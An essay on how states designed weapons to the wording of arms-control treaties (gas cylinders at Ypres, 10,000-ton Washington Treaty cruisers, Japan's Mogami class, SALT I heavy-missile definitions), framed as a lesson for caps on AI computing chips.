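# Weapons designed to treaty definitions, and what they suggest about AI chips under compute caps

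## What does it mean to design a weapon to a treaty definition?

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. Each agreement has to define the weapons it covers, and those on ships and missiles usually also set a maximum weight, size, range or number. Designing a weapon to a treaty definition means treating that wording as an engineering requirement. The designers work out exactly what the text restricts, keep the weapon within those limits, and look for military value in whatever the text leaves unrestricted. Naval architects did this with the 10,000-ton cruisers of the 1920s, and Soviet engineers did something similar in the 1970s with the SS-19, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

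Designing a weapon to a treaty definition is usually lawful. A state can comply fully with a treaty and still end up with much of the military power that the other side thought the treaty had ruled out.

The same problem arises for AI accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, and for any compute cap, a limit set by treaty or rule on how much AI computing capacity or training computation an actor may hold or use. AI development relies on thousands of these specialised chips (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), and their use leaves a measurable footprint, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes of military systems. Negotiators would therefore have something to count. But a count of operations misses a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which also affect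 its usefulness, and chip firms already design to total processing performance (TPP), the main measure in the US export rules.

### Why limits come as numbers

Governments want to restrain military power, but they cannot measure it directly. How well a cruiser fights depends on its guns, armour, speed, fuel and crew, and on the sea it fights in. Negotiators therefore limit a quantity that stands in for military power, such as tonnage or missile volume. This quantity is the measured attribute.

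Negotiators choose which attribute to use in a treaty definition largely according to what the other party can check. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and James McKeon, 2026) describes verification between states as essentially a comparison, in which each party observes what the other does and asks whether it is consistent with the agreed restrictions. This requires something observable and a limit to compare it with.

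SALT I, the interim agreement on strategic missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, shows why treaty limits need to be both verifiable and precise. Each side verified the other's compliance by "national technical means", in practice mostly satellites. The agreement limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles fly, and a satellite can photograph a silo far more easily than it can measure the missile inside. The delegations also agreed that the dimensions of silos would not be "significantly increased". Because "significantly" was open to dispute, they specified that the increase could be no more than 10 to 15 percent, according to the text in NTI's *SALT I*.

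A treaty limit on weight changes what a navy or an air force asks of its designers. Without a limit, weight is one consideration among many and a smaller ship may be good enough. Once there is a limit, the naval staff has to assume that rivals will build up to it, and any smaller ship gives up something the treaty allows. The maximum therefore tends to become the normal size. Each ton also becomes more valuable, so designers put money and ingenuity into saving weight and into qualities that add little of it.

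### Building to the limit, leaving the category, and cheating

Building to the limit, or threshold-hugging, means setting the measured attribute at or just under the legal maximum, as with a 9,900-ton cruiser under a 10,000-ton cap. The cruiser belongs to the limited category and counts against any quota for it, and an inspector who could weigh it would find no violation.

A designer may instead add or omit a feature so that the weapon falls outside the treaty's definition. The cap then does not apply to it, however powerful it is. Any dispute is about the wording of the definition, so an inspector cannot settle it by measuring the weapon.

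By contrast, a state violates a treaty when it builds a weapon that falls within the treaty's category and exceeds a limit that binds the state. States sometimes do this openly, but they usually do it secretly, as when a government declares a ship at 10,000 tons knowing that it displaces more.

A state can lawfully build a weapon right at a treaty's limit or design one that falls outside the treaty's definition. Either practice becomes definitional gaming when it recovers the capability that the negotiators meant to restrain. Building to the limit is not always gaming, since a navy may build cruisers of the maximum size because it wants cruisers that large.

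Political disputes quickly blur the distinction between exploiting a treaty's definitions and violating them. During the SALT II negotiations, the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reported allegations that the Soviet Union had exploited SALT I to the edge of legality, "if not actually violated" it. Better inspection can expose a violation, but it can't prevent a lawful design from exploiting the treaty, because inspectors will correctly report that the weapon complies. The premise of Wan and colleagues therefore seems to cover only half of the problem, since an agreement that everyone can verify perfectly may still fail because of its definitions. Panda and McKeon, who come to AI from nuclear policy, call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

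### A simple model

Let a weapon's capability be C = f(m, u), where m is the attribute the treaty measures, u is everything useful that it does not measure, and C rises with both. The treaty requires m ≤ M. The designer divides a budget B of money and engineering effort between m and u.

Without a treaty, the designer splits the budget B between m and u in whatever way gives the most capability. Let m* be the value of m in that split. If M is higher than m*, the cap changes nothing. If M is lower, the best lawful design sets m equal to M and spends the rest, B − M, on u. How much capability the cap removes then depends on how well u can substitute for m. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume a budget of 100 and a cap of half m*.

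| Relation between m and u | Best design without the cap | Best design under the cap | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes: C = m + 0.9u | m = 100, u = 0, C = 100 | m = 50, u = 50, C = 95 | 5% |
| Partial substitutes: C = √(m × u) | m = 50, u = 50, C = 50 | m = 25, u = 75, C = 43.3 | 13% |
| Strict complements: C = the smaller of m and u | m = 50, u = 50, C = 50 | m = 25, u = 75, C = 25 | 50% |

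If the measured attribute and the unmeasured one, u, are close substitutes, the cap has little effect, because halving the measured attribute reduces capability by only a twentieth. If they are strict complements, capability also falls by half, and spending more on u doesn't recover any of it.

Partial substitutes are probably the most common case, and their effect on the cap depends on money and time. With m capped at 25, the designer needs u = 100 to regain the original capability of 50. That takes a budget of 125, a quarter more than before the cap. Technical progress also helps offset the cap, without extra spending by the treaty-bound state, because it makes each unit of u cheaper. A cap with a fixed M therefore tends to become less effective over time unless something also limits u.

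Physics sometimes limits how much a designer can improve a weapon while staying under a treaty's cap. Guns, armour and engines all add weight, so a cap on a ship's tonnage limits them together, and a designer who wants more of one must usually give up some of another. This makes tonnage a fairly good attribute to measure. Negotiators can also cap several attributes at once, which moves some of the unmeasured attributes (u) into the measured ones (m).

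A cap can be worth having even when designers recover some of the lost capability, because governments also sign treaties to save money and to know what to expect from a rival. A cap may also have a narrow purpose. SALT I barred converting launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones, and a commentary on the agreement in an Aerospace Corporation document (2021) says this prevented the Soviet Union from replacing its older missiles with heavy ones. Such a ban can work as intended even while missiles that count as light grow larger.

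When a designer makes a weapon that falls outside the category, M no longer matters. The effect of the limit then depends on how much military value the weapon loses by giving up the feature that defines the category. If it loses little, the limit barely constrains the designer, however strict its number. In the first large gas attack of the First World War, the attacker accepted a real loss of this kind.

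### The Hague Declaration and the gas at Ypres

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, a group of states signed the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. In the version published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they agreed to abstain from using "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The declaration bans these projectiles entirely, so its effect depends on which weapons fit that definition.

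The Declaration was narrow in several ways. It banned only use, so a state could still develop and stockpile gas shells. It covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread gas, so on a literal reading it allowed a shell that scattered shrapnel as well. It bound the signatories only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a state outside the Declaration joined either side. NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, calls these last two provisions "exit" clauses.

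Germany's chemical shells were ineffective both on the Western Front in October 1914 and against the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops directed by the chemist Fritz Haber released chlorine from cylinders instead of firing it in projectiles. They opened 5,730 cylinders along a six-kilometre front and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* counts it as the first successful gas attack of the war.

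In terms of the model, Germany kept the gas but gave up the projectile, and with it the ability to choose a distant target and to attack in any weather. It is less certain that the army chose cylinders to stay within the Declaration, since a design can fall outside a definition unintentionally. The failure of the earlier shells was reason enough, militarily, to look for another method, and the Germans may have noticed the legal advantage only along the way.

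The case for legality rests on the Declaration's plain words, since a cylinder that stands in a trench is not a projectile. Even the British government conceded this in Parliament on 18 May 1915, when a member named Denman asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, answering for the War Office, replied that the actual terms of the Declaration forbade only projectiles (Hansard 1915).

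Tennant then gave the opposite reading in his next sentence: "Obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition", and the means of diffusing them was not. On this view, the signatories wanted to keep soldiers from choking to death, and they wrote "projectiles" because in 1899 they imagined gas arriving in shells. Tennant was a minister of a country at war with Germany, which is reason to discount his certainty to some extent. But if the signatories meant to ban all gas, they could have said so in fewer words, and "sole object" looks like the result of careful bargaining.

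The wording also varied. Britain joined the Declaration in 1907, and the accession note in the treaty series now published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, FCDO (1907), quotes the promise without the word "sole". That version would cover the shell with both shrapnel and gas. It would still not cover the cylinders used at Ypres, because it applies only to "projectiles".

A stronger case against Germany relies on Article 23(a) of the Hague rules on land warfare instead of the Declaration. The article forbade "poison or poisoned arms" without specifying how the poison was delivered. Vec's *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law* describes how the debate after Ypres drew on this much older condemnation of poisonous weapons. One objection is that if a general ban on poison already covered gas, the separate gas declaration would have been largely redundant.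 That objection has some force, though states do sometimes forbid the same thing twice.

Germany also argued that its enemies had used gas first. *The Rationale for and the Deployment of Poisonous Gas* (Payne, 2012) reports German claims that France had 30,000 shells filled with a bromine-based gas when war broke out, and that French forces fired gas projectiles between 13 and 15 April 1915. A state whose weapon falls outside a treaty's definition doesn't need this defence. A lawyer might still make both arguments in case one fails, but Germany's insistence on who began it suggests that it did not expect the word "projectiles" to persuade many people.

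The literal reading seems the better one if only the Declaration is considered, but the German position was weak under the law as a whole in 1915. The difference did not matter much to the troops in the trenches. Britain released chlorine from its own cylinders at Loos that September.

### How lawyers read a limit

Tennant's two sentences correspond to two parts of what later became the standard rule. Article 31 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires readers to interpret a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Article 32 lets them use the negotiating record to confirm that meaning, or to determine it where the text is obscure or the literal result is manifestly absurd or unreasonable. The Convention entered into force in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties,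 so it does not formally govern the Hague Declaration, the naval treaties or SALT I. Lawyers still use these articles to interpret older treaties because they regard the articles as a record of customary law.

A treaty's purpose helps to choose between possible meanings of its words, but it is much less useful for overriding words that have only one meaning. Terms such as "heavy" and "sole object" leave room to argue from purpose against a design. A figure such as 10,000 tons leaves almost none, because a ship of 9,900 tons is under it whatever the signatories hoped to achieve. Numerical limits make violations easier to prove, but they also make it harder to condemn designs that lawfully exploit the limit. An aggrieved state can still invoke Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires the parties to perform a treaty in good faith. That argument is weak when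 both sides bargained over the exact figure and knew what it left out.

A state that foresees a gap in a treaty may try to close it by announcing its own reading. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, covered such statements in guidelines that appear in the Centre for International Law's *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). One party's interpretative declaration does not modify the treaty's obligations, but it may count as one element in interpretation, alongside the other side's approval or opposition. In a treaty between two states, it becomes an authentic interpretation only if the other party accepts it. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention, an instrument that one party makes when concluding a treaty is part of the treaty's context if the other parties accept it as related.

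On 26 May 1972, the SALT I negotiators agreed on what counted as a "significant" increase in silo dimensions but not on what counted as a heavy ICBM. The chief US negotiator, Ambassador Smith, stated that a significant increase meant more than 10 to 15 percent, and the Soviet minister, Semenov, replied that this corresponded to the Soviet understanding. The US delegation also stated that it would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM then in service, after recording its regret that the Soviet side would not agree on a common definition. The lack of a common definition later allowed the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-19 as a light ICBM.

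## How did a 10,000-ton limit shape the cruisers of the 1920s?

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that carried the heaviest guns. They capped each navy's total tonnage in capital ships and agreed, with a few exceptions, to start no new ones for ten years. Cruisers were fast, medium-sized warships that scouted for the fleet and protected or hunted merchant shipping. The treaty restricted them much less, limiting the size of each ship but not how many a navy could have.

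Two articles of the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limit the size and guns of cruisers. Article XI forbids the parties to build or acquire any warship above 10,000 tons standard displacement, except capital ships and aircraft carriers. The ban also covers ships that their yards build for other countries, but not troop transports and other auxiliaries not built to fight. Article XII limits guns to 8 inches in calibre on every new warship except capital ships.

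The treaty's limits for cruisers, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, also defined capital ships. Any warship built after the treaty, other than a carrier, was a capital ship if it exceeded either limit. A navy that built an 11,000-ton cruiser was therefore supposed to count it against its battleship tonnage, so it had little reason to build one.

### Why the maximum became the normal size

According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the negotiators based the 10,000-ton cruiser limit on the British Hawkins class, which was already at sea. Under a lower limit, Britain could not have replaced these new ships with anything as large. The Americans had no reason to object, because they wanted big cruisers too. The encyclopedia article *Pensacola-class cruiser* traces the first American treaty cruisers back to 1918, when the US Navy concluded that the Hawkins class outclassed every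 cruiser it had. American planners also expected to fight Japan across the Pacific, where they had few bases, so they needed long-range cruisers, which required large hulls. Article XIX of the treaty added to this need by barring the United States from fortifying new bases in most of its western Pacific islands.

Some American officers nevertheless blamed the conference for the type. In a 1931 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American writer argued that the conference had created a ship that "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the war had given European navies no reason to want it. This seems only half right. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, dates the first American design work on a cruiser with 8-inch guns to 1919, before the conference. The treaty then made the type the standard that all five navies had to match.

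The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing limits on all types of ship. Britain refused his cruiser totals because it believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. According to Naval Gazing, the argument became so heated that the delegates dropped all limits on the number and total tonnage of smaller warships.

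Because the treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, building each cruiser to the maximum size cost a navy only money. Under a total limit of 300,000 tons, for example, it would have had to choose between thirty ships of 10,000 tons and forty-six of 6,500. The Naval Historical Society of Australia notes that all the signatories decided to build up to the treaty's limits. The 1931 writer explained that the US Navy felt it must have these cruisers because they were the largest the treaty allowed and because other navies had them.

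Britain is the best evidence that rivalry produced this result, since it wanted many smaller cruisers and built big ones anyway. In the lecture *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, Braisted (1991) counts thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns under construction for the British Empire in 1927. Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had laid down two of the eight that Congress authorised in 1924. At the Geneva conference that summer, Britain proposed strict limits on these ships, and the conference failed. By February 1929 the American programme had grown to 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, of which 23 were to carry 8-inch guns.

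The lack of a limit on total cruiser tonnage only partly explains the American preference for 10,000-ton ships. In 1927 the General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the US Secretary of the Navy, favoured a total of 300,000 tons but still wanted 10,000-ton ships. It opposed dividing cruisers into sub-classes because the United States might then have had to build smaller ships with a shorter range. The Americans would probably have chosen large cruisers under any rule because of their geography.

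The 8-inch gun is harder to justify on its merits. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on naval limitation, later rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because the smaller gun fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He had a bargaining motive, since a high rating made Britain's 6-inch cruisers count for more under a shared ceiling. Even so, his rating gave the 8-inch gun only a small advantage, though every navy treated it as essential.

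### What the treaty weighed

A ship weighs very different amounts with full tanks and with empty ones, so a limit in tons means little until the parties agree on when to weigh it. The US Navy used what it called normal displacement, which included two-thirds of the fuel and stores, as the Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1929) explains. The treaty introduced standard displacement instead, and designers could find something to use in most of its clauses:

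- The ship is "complete, fully manned, engined". A navy had to weigh a finished ship with its machinery and crew, and could not quote the weight of a bare hull.
- It is "equipped ready for sea, including all armament and ammunition". Guns, turrets and shells all count, but the text gives no number of shells per gun.
- It has food and fresh water for the crew, and stores and implements "that are intended to be carried in war". This depends on an intention, which only the navy concerned could know.
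- It is "without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Feed water supplies the boilers. These are the only two items that the definition leaves out.
- A ton is 2,240 pounds. Ships already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage that their own navies had given them.

The exemption for completed ships caused trouble within five years. According to Braisted, the British revealed at Geneva in 1927 that they had measured their capital ships in "legend" tons, a British measure, and that the fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons. The Americans had thought they were getting parity, but the treaty's table had listed the ships Britain could keep at only 580,450 tons.

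The treaty left fuel out of a ship's tonnage at the Americans' request. Suppose two navies each build a 10,000-ton cruiser, one needing 1,500 tons of fuel and the other 3,000. If the treaty had counted two-thirds of the fuel, the long-range ship would have had 1,000 tons less for its hull, guns and armour. American delegates pointed out that this would make their ships weaker than Italian ones, which only had to cross the Mediterranean. With fuel excluded, the long-range ship still needed a bigger hull to hold its tanks, but this used much less of its tonnage than counting the fuel would have.

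The effect is easy to see in USS *Pensacola*, the first American treaty cruiser. History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers* gives a standard displacement of 9,097 tons, a loaded displacement of 11,512 tons and a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 15 knots. The US Navy's fuel tables for 1941 and 1942, *Cruisers, Heavy (CA)*, list the ship's mean wartime steaming displacement as 13,100 tons, 44 percent more than its standard displacement. Some of the increase came from wartime equipment, but most of it was probably fuel and other liquids. By comparison, Italy's *Zara* class could steam only about 5,000 nautical miles at 16 knots.

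Designers also used liquids as protection. Large warships had layers of compartments along their sides to absorb torpedo explosions, and these worked better when some of them held liquid. If a navy filled them with fuel oil, the oil's weight didn't count toward the limit, because the treaty's definition explicitly excluded fuel. Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the two battleships the treaty allowed it to build, had compartments for water. *Naval Gazing* mentions a dodge for water too, which was to keep such compartments dry most of the time and not count the water.

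This was a weaker position than the one on oil. Water that a ship will carry in battle is neither fuel nor reserve feed water, and a strict reader could say that the ship was not "ready for sea" without it. The best reply is that the definition lists what to include, and protective water isn't on the list. Commenters on Naval Gazing describe other tricks, such as reclassifying half of a cruiser's ammunition stowage as an emergency reserve and balancing turrets with "reserve feed water" instead of lead. Both claims are uncertain, because neither is tied to a named ship and the blog's author did not recognise the turret story.

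Under the treaty, a navy could also add up to 3,000 tons to an existing capital ship or carrier for defence against aircraft and submarines, by fitting armoured decks or bulges, which are extra compartments on the outside of the hull. With minor exceptions, it could not change the side armour or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of the main guns. A thicker deck also protects a ship against shells that fall steeply from long range, so a navy could improve its battleships for a gun duel without breaking the rule.

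The United States stretched the allowance much further. It converted two unfinished battle cruisers, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers of 36,000 tons, although the treaty set a special maximum of 33,000 tons for them. The US argued that the 3,000-ton allowance also applied to these ships, and its records listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk. This reading seems strained, since the parties wrote the allowance for rebuilding ships they had kept and had already set a separate limit for conversions. But the US made its case openly, unlike the navies that later hid excess weight in their cruisers.

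### What *Pensacola* gave up

*Pensacola*'s designers used most of their 10,000 tons for guns and speed, which left less for armour. The ship carried ten 8-inch guns and could reach 32.5 knots. Its belt, the armour along the waterline, was only 2.5 to 4 inches thick, and most of the armoured deck was 1 inch thick.

A rough estimate shows how little of the ship's weight was armor. Steel one inch thick weighs about 40.8 pounds per square foot. The table assumes a protected length of 300 feet, a belt 12 feet high on each side and a deck 60 feet wide. These dimensions are illustrative and not taken from the ship's plans. The table compares *Pensacola*'s thinnest belt and basic deck with the main thicknesses of the Italian *Zara* class.

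| Item | Weight per inch | *Pensacola*'s thickness | *Zara*'s thickness on the same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt | 131 tons | 2.5 in: 330 tons | 5.9 in: 770 tons |
| Deck | 328 tons | 1 in: 330 tons | 2.8 in: 920 tons |
| Belt and deck together | | 660 tons | 1,690 tons |
| Rest of the ship | | about 8,440 tons | about 8,440 tons |
| Standard displacement | | about 9,100 tons | about 10,130 tons |

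On these assumptions, belt and deck armour took about 7 percent of *Pensacola*'s treaty weight, and hull, machinery, guns, ammunition, crew and stores took the rest. A belt and deck as thick as *Zara*'s would have pushed the ship just over the limit. The real excess would be larger, because a hull must be stronger to carry heavier plates and *Zara* also had 150 mm of armour on its turrets.

According to Navypedia, *Pensacola*'s reduced armour kept out 130 mm destroyer shells at medium range, but 8-inch shells could penetrate it at any distance. The US Navy still listed the ship as a light cruiser in 1929. Designers had also put the heavier three-gun turrets above the two-gun ones, which allowed a finer hull but made the ship top-heavy. It rolled badly until shipyards altered it in the 1930s.

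British designers made a different trade-off in the Kent class, which they began at about the same time. They wanted a long, high-sided hull that could handle bad weather, and they gave up the armour belt. Navypedia's entry on the class describes boxes of armour up to 111 mm thick around the magazines, where the ammunition was stored, while the machinery had 25 mm bulkheads and a 32 mm deck. British builders also left the aircraft catapult off at least one of their treaty cruisers until they knew it would fit within 10,000 tons.

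Italy favoured speed over protection in its first treaty cruisers, *Trento* and *Trieste*. *Trento* reached 35.6 knots on trials, although about 31 was normal in service, and had a 70 mm armour belt. France went further and gave its first pair, *Duquesne* and *Tourville*, almost no armour. A 1931 writer observed that ships with 8-inch guns and little protection against 8-inch shells "cannot long survive contact with each other".

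### Who kept to 10,000 tons

Cruisers were often either well under the 10,000-ton limit or well over it, in violation of the treaty. Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Kent (1926); Warship; Cruiser* gives *Kent*'s displacement as 9,750 tons. The table compares *Kent* and *Pensacola* with the lightest and heaviest of the four *Zara*-class ships, which Italy officially presented as complying with the treaty.

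| Ship | Standard displacement (tons) | Difference from the limit | Side armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 9,097 | 903 under (9%) | 64 to 102 mm |
| *Kent* (Britain) | 9,750 | 250 under (2.5%) | No belt; armoured boxes around the magazines |
| *Fiume* (Italy) | 11,326 | 1,326 over (13%) | 150 mm |
| *Gorizia* (Italy) | 11,712 | 1,712 over (17%) | 150 mm |

*Pensacola*'s shortfall was almost certainly a mistake. A navy doesn't deliberately leave a tenth of its allowance unused on a ship with a thin belt, and on the figures above, the spare 900 tons would have been enough for another 2.7 inches of deck armor. Designers had to estimate a ship's weight years before anyone could measure it, so a navy that meant to comply had to err on the light side. Later American designers used the margin. According to the newspaper report *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, weight savings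 had gone into decks thick enough to stop an 8-inch shell over part of the battle range.

Italy deliberately exceeded the limit. Some Italian commanders disliked the thin protection of the *Trento* class and asked for a ship with eight 8-inch guns, a speed of at least 32 knots and a 200 mm belt. The designers soon found that this was impossible in 10,000 tons. The naval command then agreed to go over the limit, but told the designers to save as much weight as they could. They cut the belt to 150 mm, removed the torpedo tubes and used two propellers instead of four, but the ships were still at least 1,300 tons too heavy.

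Japan also exceeded the limits. Naval Gazing calls the Japanese cheating extensive and says the navy disregarded the tonnage clauses "when they felt like it". It considers the *Mogami* class of the 1930s probably the worst offenders. As with Italy, the excess seems to have been deliberate, although poor estimates may account for some of the extra weight in any overweight ship.

Some cruisers also became slightly heavier in service. According to the British class entry in *Allied Warships*, modifications shortly before the Second World War took the Kent class to 10,300 tons, 3 percent over the old limit. The ships reached that weight only after years of added armour and anti-aircraft guns.

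### *Gorizia* at Gibraltar

The treaty had no inspection clause. The parties had to tell each other the standard displacement, length, beam and draught of new capital ships and carriers, and of warships they built for countries outside the treaty. They did not have to report anything about cruisers for their own navies, so the official tonnage of an Italian cruiser was the figure Italy chose to publish.

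A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so foreign officers who knew the shape of a cruiser's hull and its draught, the depth to which it sinks, could calculate its weight. For the *Zara* class, if the waterline area is about 70 percent of length times beam, each centimetre of draught corresponds to roughly 27 metric tons. *Gorizia*'s excess of 1,712 tons would therefore have pushed it about 65 cm deeper into the water. But the ship also carried up to 2,400 tons of fuel, which changed its draught by about 90 cm between full and empty tanks, so an observer on a quay could not tell an overweight cruiser from a well-fuelled one. Excluding fuel from the limit had made it fairer between navies, but it also hid violations.

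Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could easily hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent by reporting a false draught, but that cheating beyond that becomes increasingly obvious. Italy's cruisers exceeded the limit by 13 to 17 percent, well below that threshold.

In August 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was on its way home from Germany after evacuating Italian civilians from the Spanish Civil War. The night after it left Tangier, a tank of aviation fuel exploded in the forward part of the ship. The damage was serious, and on 25 August the cruiser went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. In dry dock the whole underwater hull was visible, and the dockyard could presumably see how much fuel was on board. British officials examined the ship and concluded that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit.

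Britain made no formal complaint. Its reasons can only be inferred, but a complaint would not have achieved much. The treaty had no penalty and no procedure for disputes over a ship's weight, its initial term ended on 31 December 1936, and *Gorizia* had been in service for more than four years. The repairs were finished by 9 September, and the ship sailed for La Spezia.

### Did the limit still restrain anything?

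The naval historian Stephen Roskill, in a passage quoted by the historian Joseph Moretz, called the naval treaties the most ineffective of all measures to prevent war and the most dangerous to the nations that loyally kept them. The cruisers give his view some support. Royal Museums Greenwich describes the Kent class as apparently inferior to foreign cruisers of the same size, but some of those foreign ships were heavier, and a *Zara* displaced nearly 2,000 tons more than *Kent*.

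The 1931 writer complained instead that the limit had raised naval spending "all along the line", because every navy now had to buy the expensive type and then find ways to counter it. That is plausible if navies would otherwise have built cheap 6-inch cruisers. But he also recalled that before the conference, light cruisers and battle cruisers together were "making a joke of national budgets", and the treaty cruiser looks like a saving compared with that race.

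The strongest evidence that the limit restrained designers is that Italy had to break it to build a fast, well-armed and well-protected cruiser. If such a ship had been possible within 10,000 tons in 1928, the Italian command would have had no reason to authorise an illegal one. Even then, it kept the ships to about 11,500 tons by giving up torpedo tubes and 50 mm of belt armour. Navies followed the 8-inch limit on guns more closely, and the Italian ships also complied with it. Larger guns would have been easy to notice because guns are in plain view on deck and larger ones need visibly larger turrets.

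The limit also kept navies from answering these cruisers with larger ones. The 1931 writer thought the natural answer to the treaty cruiser was a faster "super-cruiser" of 16,000 tons with guns of 10 inches or more. Without the treaty, some navy would probably have built one and its rivals would have followed. He could propose it only as a replacement for battleships, because the treaty would have counted it as one.

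## What did navies build when the London treaties narrowed the definitions?

The Washington treaty did not limit how many cruisers each navy could build, so the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to negotiate a limit. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), their plans conflicted. The Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with a cruiser limit of around 250,000 tons, which suited their building programme. The British wanted to separate the 10,000-ton cruiser from a light type of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. They could afford the 70 cruisers they wanted only if most were small, but even 70 small ones would have totalled 525,000 tons, about twice the American figure. The Japanese cared more about ratios than about types. Their planners calculated that the navy needed 70 percent of an enemy's strength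 to win in home waters, and the Washington treaty allowed it only 60 percent in battleships.

The conference failed, but the same three powers reached agreement in London in 1930, partly because nobody wanted a second failure and partly because the Depression had strained every government's finances.

### Two kinds of cruiser

The London Naval Treaty of 22 April 1930, whose text appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defined a cruiser as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or carrier, that displaced more than 1,850 tons or carried a gun above 5.1 inches. Cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches (155 mm) became known as heavy cruisers and the rest as light cruisers, though either kind could still displace 10,000 tons. The treaty also capped the total tonnage each navy could have in each category at the end of 1936. France and Italy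 signed the treaty but did not accept these totals.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
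| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 tons | 541,700 tons | 367,050 tons | 70% |

In November 1929 the Japanese cabinet resolved to demand 70 percent of American tonnage both overall and in heavy cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan got the overall figure almost exactly, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The Americans softened this by planning to complete only fifteen of their eighteen heavy cruisers by 1935, which put Japan at about 72 percent for most of the treaty's term. The shortfall still mattered to the Japanese navy. Ramold (2022), in *London Naval Treaty*, explains that Japan wanted many heavily armed cruisers to support a battle fleet that the Washington treaty had kept small.

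The treaty contains an exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers. The United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy ones, so the negotiators valued a ton of heavy cruiser at roughly a ton and a half of light cruiser. That premium for the 8-inch gun was much larger than the one Admiral Jones had allowed when he rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one.

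Article 19 left one ambiguity. It limited new construction "in any category" to what a navy needed to fill its allowance or replace old ships, but "category" could have meant cruisers as a whole. Within weeks of the signing, the US government wrote to Japan and Britain that heavy and light cruisers were separate categories, and both governments confirmed this in writing. In 1972, American negotiators failed to get the same kind of acceptance for their definition of a heavy missile.

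### Fifteen guns on 8,500 tons

Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers. According to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*, it could still lawfully build 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936. The naval staff divided this into four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, leaving 55 tons unused.

The four larger ships became the *Mogami* class. The staff asked for fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five three-gun turrets, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots and enough armour around the magazines to stop 8-inch shells. These requirements were more demanding than those for Japan's 10,000-ton cruisers. Designers welded much of the hull to save weight, but by 1931 the design had reached 9,500 tons. Japan still declared 8,500 tons. When British naval intelligence passed on the figure in 1935, the Royal Navy's head of ship design reportedly said that the Japanese were either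 lying or building in cardboard.

The treaty capped the calibre of a light cruiser's guns but not their number, so the Japanese put more guns on each ship. A full salvo was fifteen shells of about 56 kg each, or some 840 kg in total. The guns were also accurate. In manoeuvres in August 1938, *Mikuma*, the second ship of the class, fired salvos at 20,000 metres that fell in a much tighter pattern than those of Japan's older 8-inch cruisers, according to NavWeaps.

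The staff had also required that dockyards be able to replace the triple turrets quickly with twin 8-inch ones. The London Treaty did not forbid this, because it classified cruisers by the guns they carried, not the guns their hulls could take. Japan made the exchange in 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired, and reused the old turrets on the *Yamato*-class battleships, on a light cruiser and in shore batteries. It also switched the two 8,450-ton ships, the *Tone* class, to 8-inch guns while they were under construction. If Japan had rearmed the four *Mogamis* before the end of 1936, it would have had sixteen heavy cruisers against a limit of twelve.

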